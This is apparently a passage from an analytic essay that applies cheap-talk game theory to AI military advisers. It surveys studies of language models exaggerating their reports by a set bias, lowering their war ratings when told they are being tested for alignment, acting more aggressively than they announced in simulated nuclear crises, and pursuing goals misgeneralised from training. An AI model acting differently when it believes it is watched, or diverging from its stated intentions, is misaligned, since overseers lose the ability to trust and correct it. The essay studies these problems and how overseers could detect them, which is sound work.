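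Models from different developers are better candidates. Collina and colleagues show that if each model's goal equals the user's on average, with independent errors, a large enough group will satisfy their condition. For ten actions, ten states and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives about 415 models as enough for an ε of 0.1. This figure is cautious, so fewer might be enough. But there are far fewer than 415 developers, and their models share so much training data that the errors are unlikely to be independent.

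Adding more models doesn't reduce an error they all share. Suppose training pushes every model towards recommending ten points too many, and individual models differ from this by up to four points either way. Their biases then range from six to 14 points too many, so no weighted average of them is zero. If individual models differed by up to 20 points either way, some would be biased in the opposite direction and a weighted average could be zero. The biases can cancel only if these individual differences are larger than the shared error, and comparing the models with each other shows only how much they differ.

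Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of models can come closer to a person's values than any single one. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt, had a language model rate films under each, and compared the ratings with those of human viewers. The best weighted mixture had a squared error more than 70% lower than that of the best single variation. A plain average did worse than the best single variation, which suggests the errors were not independent noise around the right answer. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's survey answers better than any one of the models did.

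These results are encouraging about stated opinions, but they measure average error, while the theorem is mainly about the largest error over all outcomes. A planner's film ratings or survey answers may not show what it would pursue in a war. The researchers also needed the human answers to find the best mixture. The commander doesn't have to find the mixture, but she needs some comparable evidence about the planners' goals to tell whether a good one exists.

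## Do trained AI systems advise the way the models predict?

Recent experiments have put AI systems in the adviser's role. Language models reveal far more than is possible in equilibrium, while simple learning algorithms either settle near an equilibrium or never settle. But the researchers chose the adviser's bias in these experiments. There is less evidence about goals that a system picks up in training, and it suggests that a fixed bias b describes them poorly.

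### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the planner's side of the commander's game. Each prompt gave the right share to six decimal places, the bias and the adviser's goal, and asked for a single message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed accuracy and honesty. The models sent 39,569 messages, including replies to two later prompts that contained hints.

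The table shows the fraction of uncertainty about the right share that a message removes, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
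| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The models typically announced the right share plus their bias. With a bias of 0.04 and a right share of 0.40, the message was "0.44". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and even models told that honesty was important sent the inflated number. The paper's title calls these advisers truthful, but "informative" would be more accurate, because nearly every figure is false by a constant amount, which the commander can subtract.

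At a bias of 0.04, even a commander who takes these numbers literally loses only 0.0016, against 0.0132 in the four-interval equilibrium.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the adviser would have done worse by playing the equilibrium. Their simulated receiver learns what each message means on average, so it undoes a constant exaggeration and leaves the adviser with a loss of b², or 0.0016. In the equilibrium, the loss would have been 0.0148. However, this receiver adapts to the model's messages after they have all been sent, which in effect gives the model the power to commit that the planner lacks. Against a commander who already subtracts 0.04, a planner that saw 0.40 would gain by reporting 0.48, but the models didn't add this second exaggeration.

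Perhaps the AI systems reported as a level-1 speaker would, as if the receiver would believe them. Or training may have given them something like Kartik's lying cost, which also produced an exaggeration of 0.04 in the earlier example. One could test which explanation fits by telling a system that the receiver will subtract 0.04. A system that optimizes only for the outcome should then report 0.48, while one with that lying cost should stay at 0.44. The benchmark doesn't include this prompt.

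### What the models do with a hint

Another prompt specified that equilibrium messages name intervals and gave the number of intervals in the best equilibrium. A control prompt gave a number two higher, although no equilibrium has that many intervals at any bias tested. A model could detect this error by working out the intervals.

| Model | Names a correct interval after the right hint | Names a correct interval after the wrong hint |
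|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | at most 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | at most 1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | at most 1% |
| The four models without extended reasoning | under 1% | under 1% |

The four reasoning models can therefore produce the equilibrium, but none of them did so without the hint. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes gave the true intervals despite the wrong number. GPT-5.5 may have calculated the intervals after the right hint, or it may produce a partition for whatever number it receives. The models have also probably seen the formula in training, since it is standard.

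The hint usually hurt the models that received it. It raised the adviser's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

The AI systems showed no strategic vagueness in this benchmark, which is mildly reassuring, but vagueness would have gained them nothing here. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the next experiment should use a setting where vagueness would benefit the AI systems.

### The decoder error

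The first analysis of the hint experiment produced a badly wrong result. Scoring a message requires a decoder, a program that turns the message into the share a receiver would commit. The researchers' decoder read the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the right shares. This worked for messages such as "0.44".

After a hint, however, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in the next. The decoder read these as 7 and 0.51 and put them on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the decoder scored it as distinguishing only two intervals, with an information score of 0.17.

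The corrected decoder reads a stated interval as its midpoint, fits a line only to plain numbers, and reads a bare label as the average state in which the model used it. With this decoder, GPT-5.5's score rises to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The researchers also added a check that involves no fitting. It extracts the interval from the text, compares it with the equilibrium intervals, and checks whether it contains the true state. The percentages in the table above come from this check.

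They also found a mistake in the procedure for counting intervals, which penalised each extra interval so heavily that it could never report more than two. Neither error affects the main finding about plain numbers, but a real receiver could make the first one too. A commander who misreads the format of her planner's messages may conclude that an informative planner is babbling.

### Advisers that learn by trial and error

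*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that, unlike a language model, has no other training and learns only from its payoffs in the game. The adviser uses Q-learning, which here means it keeps a table of how well each message has worked in each state. It mostly sends the messages with the best record and occasionally tries another at random. The receiver always knows the adviser's current strategy and responds optimally, but doesn't try to influence what the adviser learns.

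When both sides want the same thing, this adviser learns to be informative even if it starts by babbling. With 21 possible states, any strategy it settles on gives the receiver at least 98% of the possible benefit. In the main simulations it never fully revealed the state, because it sometimes sends random messages to experiment. The receiver knows that any message might be random, so she acts slightly closer to the average than the message suggests, and the adviser learns to exaggerate to compensate.

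Calvano and colleagues prove that the adviser never settles if its bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. It could only settle near an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is stable under this kind of learning when the bias is that large. With 21 states the threshold is 0.025, so the result covers a planner with a bias of 0.04.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser used one or a few vague messages for the highest states and a constantly changing code for the rest. Suppose the right share is 0.20. The planner learns that the message for 0.30 leads to a share that gives it a higher payoff, so it starts sending that message. Similar shifts happen at other low shares, and the message for the lowest share falls out of use. Only random experiments now produce that message, so the commander can infer almost nothing from it and commits about half the reserve. The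 abandoned message then becomes useful to the planner when the right share is near the middle of the range. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

The code is precise at any given moment, and both sides do better on average than in the best equilibrium of the standard game. Crawford and Sobel's limits don't rule this out, because they apply to strategies that neither side would gain by changing, and this adviser keeps changing its strategy.

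The commander benefits only if she keeps up with changes in what the messages mean. A message that meant "commit almost nothing" last month may now mean "commit nearly half", so using an old codebook could be worse than having none. Calvano and colleagues show that their results still hold if the receiver has to learn the code, provided she learns faster than the adviser. They suspect that a slower receiver would get less information, which is the more worrying case for a person advised by a system that updates often.

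In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both sides learn by trial and error in a game with six states. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels between 0 and 0.5. Most runs settled at or very near an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, it was the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in their game.

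The algorithms matched the theory less well when the bias was small. With only six states, full truth-telling is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but the algorithms reached it only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of 0.05, they had already moved to the coarser equilibrium that theory predicts for biases just above 0.1. This is evidence against assuming that the parties will find the finest partition.

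The two studies probably differ on whether communication settles because they model experimentation and the receiver differently. Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation fall to zero, and their receiver learns as gradually as the adviser. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the adviser keeps experimenting and the receiver reacts at once. The same bias can therefore lead to a vague code that stays stable or a more precise one that keeps shifting, depending on how the system and its users adapt.

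In one robustness check, Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones. The receiver then lost more than if she had ignored every message, and the adviser gained. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that it has to do with cases in which the receiver has several equally good actions. Evidently, a receiver who learns by trial and error can lose on average by listening, unlike a Bayesian receiver.

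### Who chose the bias?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues wrote the bias into a prompt, and the other two teams wrote it into a reward. These experiments show how a system pursues a goal that somebody specified. A language model that reads "your payoff is highest at the state plus 0.04" may be role-playing, and it might advise quite differently when pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways training can produce goals that developers did not intend. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the system may draw the wrong lesson from correct rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

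That agent's error was zero in every training level and large once the coin was moved, so its bias was not constant. A commander who estimated b from the training levels would have put it at zero and trusted the agent completely.

### Are trained goals stable enough to count as a bias?

If b is to be a fixed number, the planner must make the same trade-offs in every setting. Suppose the planner cares about accuracy as the commander does but also values larger commitments for their own sake, so that its loss is

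(a − ω)² − 2ka.

Its favourite share is then ω + k. The bias k is the rate at which it trades accuracy for size, so the bias changes with the setting if that rate does.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rates change. They asked five language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life in one region or receiving a sum of money. They posed the choices either on their own or as part of a task to write a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The study covers more than 1.2 million choices, including those from a separate test about countries.

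The broad order of the models' preferences was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61% of the 50 outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. If the planner's k varied by this factor, a bias of 0.04 in one setting would be 0.099 in another. The best equilibrium would shrink from four intervals to two, and the commander's loss would rise from 0.013 to 0.031.

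Changing the setting had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt, so these shifts aren't just noise. The model's own preferences may not have changed, only its idea of what the reader wants, and Trhlik and colleagues can't tell which. The distinction matters little to a commander who has to predict the advice. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama 8B the least, which doesn't support the hope that more capable models will settle on one set of values.

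A single sentence in a prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

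The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 of the 20 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, as there was no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

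A commander who estimated her planner's priorities in an announced test would therefore get both the level and the weights wrong. Chupilkin cautions that this does not prove deception, and that behaviour of this kind can't reveal intentions or stable preferences. The sentence announcing the test is unusually blunt, and subtler signs of a test might have less effect.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), however, cites findings that larger models have more consistent preferences, and notes that developers increasingly train for consistency directly, but it also reports that models' personas still drift over long conversations. Even consistent answers may be a poor guide to how a model behaves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work in which models' measured preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they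 performed tasks.

A system may also lack a consistent aim even when the question stays the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into squared bias and variance, the same two parts as the commander's loss from a planner with an uncertain bias. Here, variance measures how much one model's answers to the same question differ. They collected at least 30 answers per question from several 2025 models, on science problems, programming tasks and questionnaires about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and perhaps less.

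A receiver of advice can correct for inconsistency more easily than for bias. Suppose the planner's recommendations are 0.04 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the commander follows one recommendation, her expected loss is 0.0416. If she asks 25 times and takes the average, the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.0016 and her expected loss falls to 0.0032. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging reduces variance in this way but does not reduce bias. They add that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because actions can't be undone. One advantage of advice over delegation is that a commander can ask again before anyone acts.

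### Language models in war games and military planning

The running example is close to current practice. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), US national security agencies are exploring AI systems that draft courses of action and advise commanders under pressure.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. The models were decision makers rather than advisers, but each turn they announced an intention and separately chose an action. Their actions matched their announced intentions about 70% of the time.

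Claude's announcements were accurate 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. This behavior resembles that of the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth while little is at stake. A commander who judged Claude by its early turns would have trusted it too much.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 means battlefield use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. It may have had the same goal in both cases, since a player who wants to avoid defeat has reason to be patient while there is time, but not on the last turn. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from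 that of the rest of the story.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the planner's job. It gave 20 models the documents a military staff would receive in ten invented crises and asked each for a mission analysis, the brief that defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Military planners wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model graded the briefs against them. On a sample, the grading model agreed with the majority of four human planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another.

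The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document answered, but only 33% of those that required a judgment not stated in any document. They were especially weak on what the commander still needed to find out before deciding. At least 60% of failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. Each brief also contained three to five mistakes that the planners had listed in advance, such as treating a doubtful report as fact.

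Omissions are hard for the commander to spot because nothing in the brief looks wrong. A planner that never lies but leaves out whatever doesn't suit it would also produce omissions. The scores don't show whether she would do better without the models, because there are no briefs by human staff for comparison.

### Can any of these studies tell a different goal from a mistake?

One of the invented crises in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test involves an operation to protect civilians in Cuba. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, which need separate approval, and a good brief keeps the two apart. A model that merges them may have missed the distinction, or it may favour regime change. The grader sees only the brief and marks it wrong either way. This is deliberate, because the benchmark's rules require every item to be visible in the brief rather than in the intent behind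 it.

The players in Payne's games faced the same difficulty. Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne had Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude described the escalation as deliberate. If that reasoning is a faithful account, it helps to distinguish a bluff from a mistake. But the role gave Claude the goal of prevailing in the crisis, so even a deliberate bluff reveals little about what Claude would want as an adviser.

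Hägele and colleagues' method can separate consistent errors from erratic ones, but a consistent error need not come from a goal. A planner that always recommends four points too many may have a larger battle as its goal, or it may be misreading a sensor. The method also needs a known right answer, which military planning rarely has.

The cheap-talk benchmark does make the distinction. Every model reported the state exactly when the bias was zero, so the extra 0.04 at a bias of 0.04 can't come from misreading the number. This comparison was possible only because the experimenters could set the bias to zero and leave everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a goal acquired in training.

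A commander could get better evidence of a suspected goal by varying how much a large commitment would serve it. If she worries that her planner likes to see vehicles moving, she could write two versions of a scenario with the same right share, one in which a large commitment moves 600 vehicles and one in which it moves 200. A merely careless planner would have no reason to recommend a larger share in the first version. If the planner's answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the goal makes the average answer 0.04 higher in the first version, she would need about 200 answers to each version before the difference was twice its standard error. Collecting that many is practical with a language model. But she would learn only about the goal she tested for, and given Chupilkin's result, she would have to keep the planner from noticing the test.
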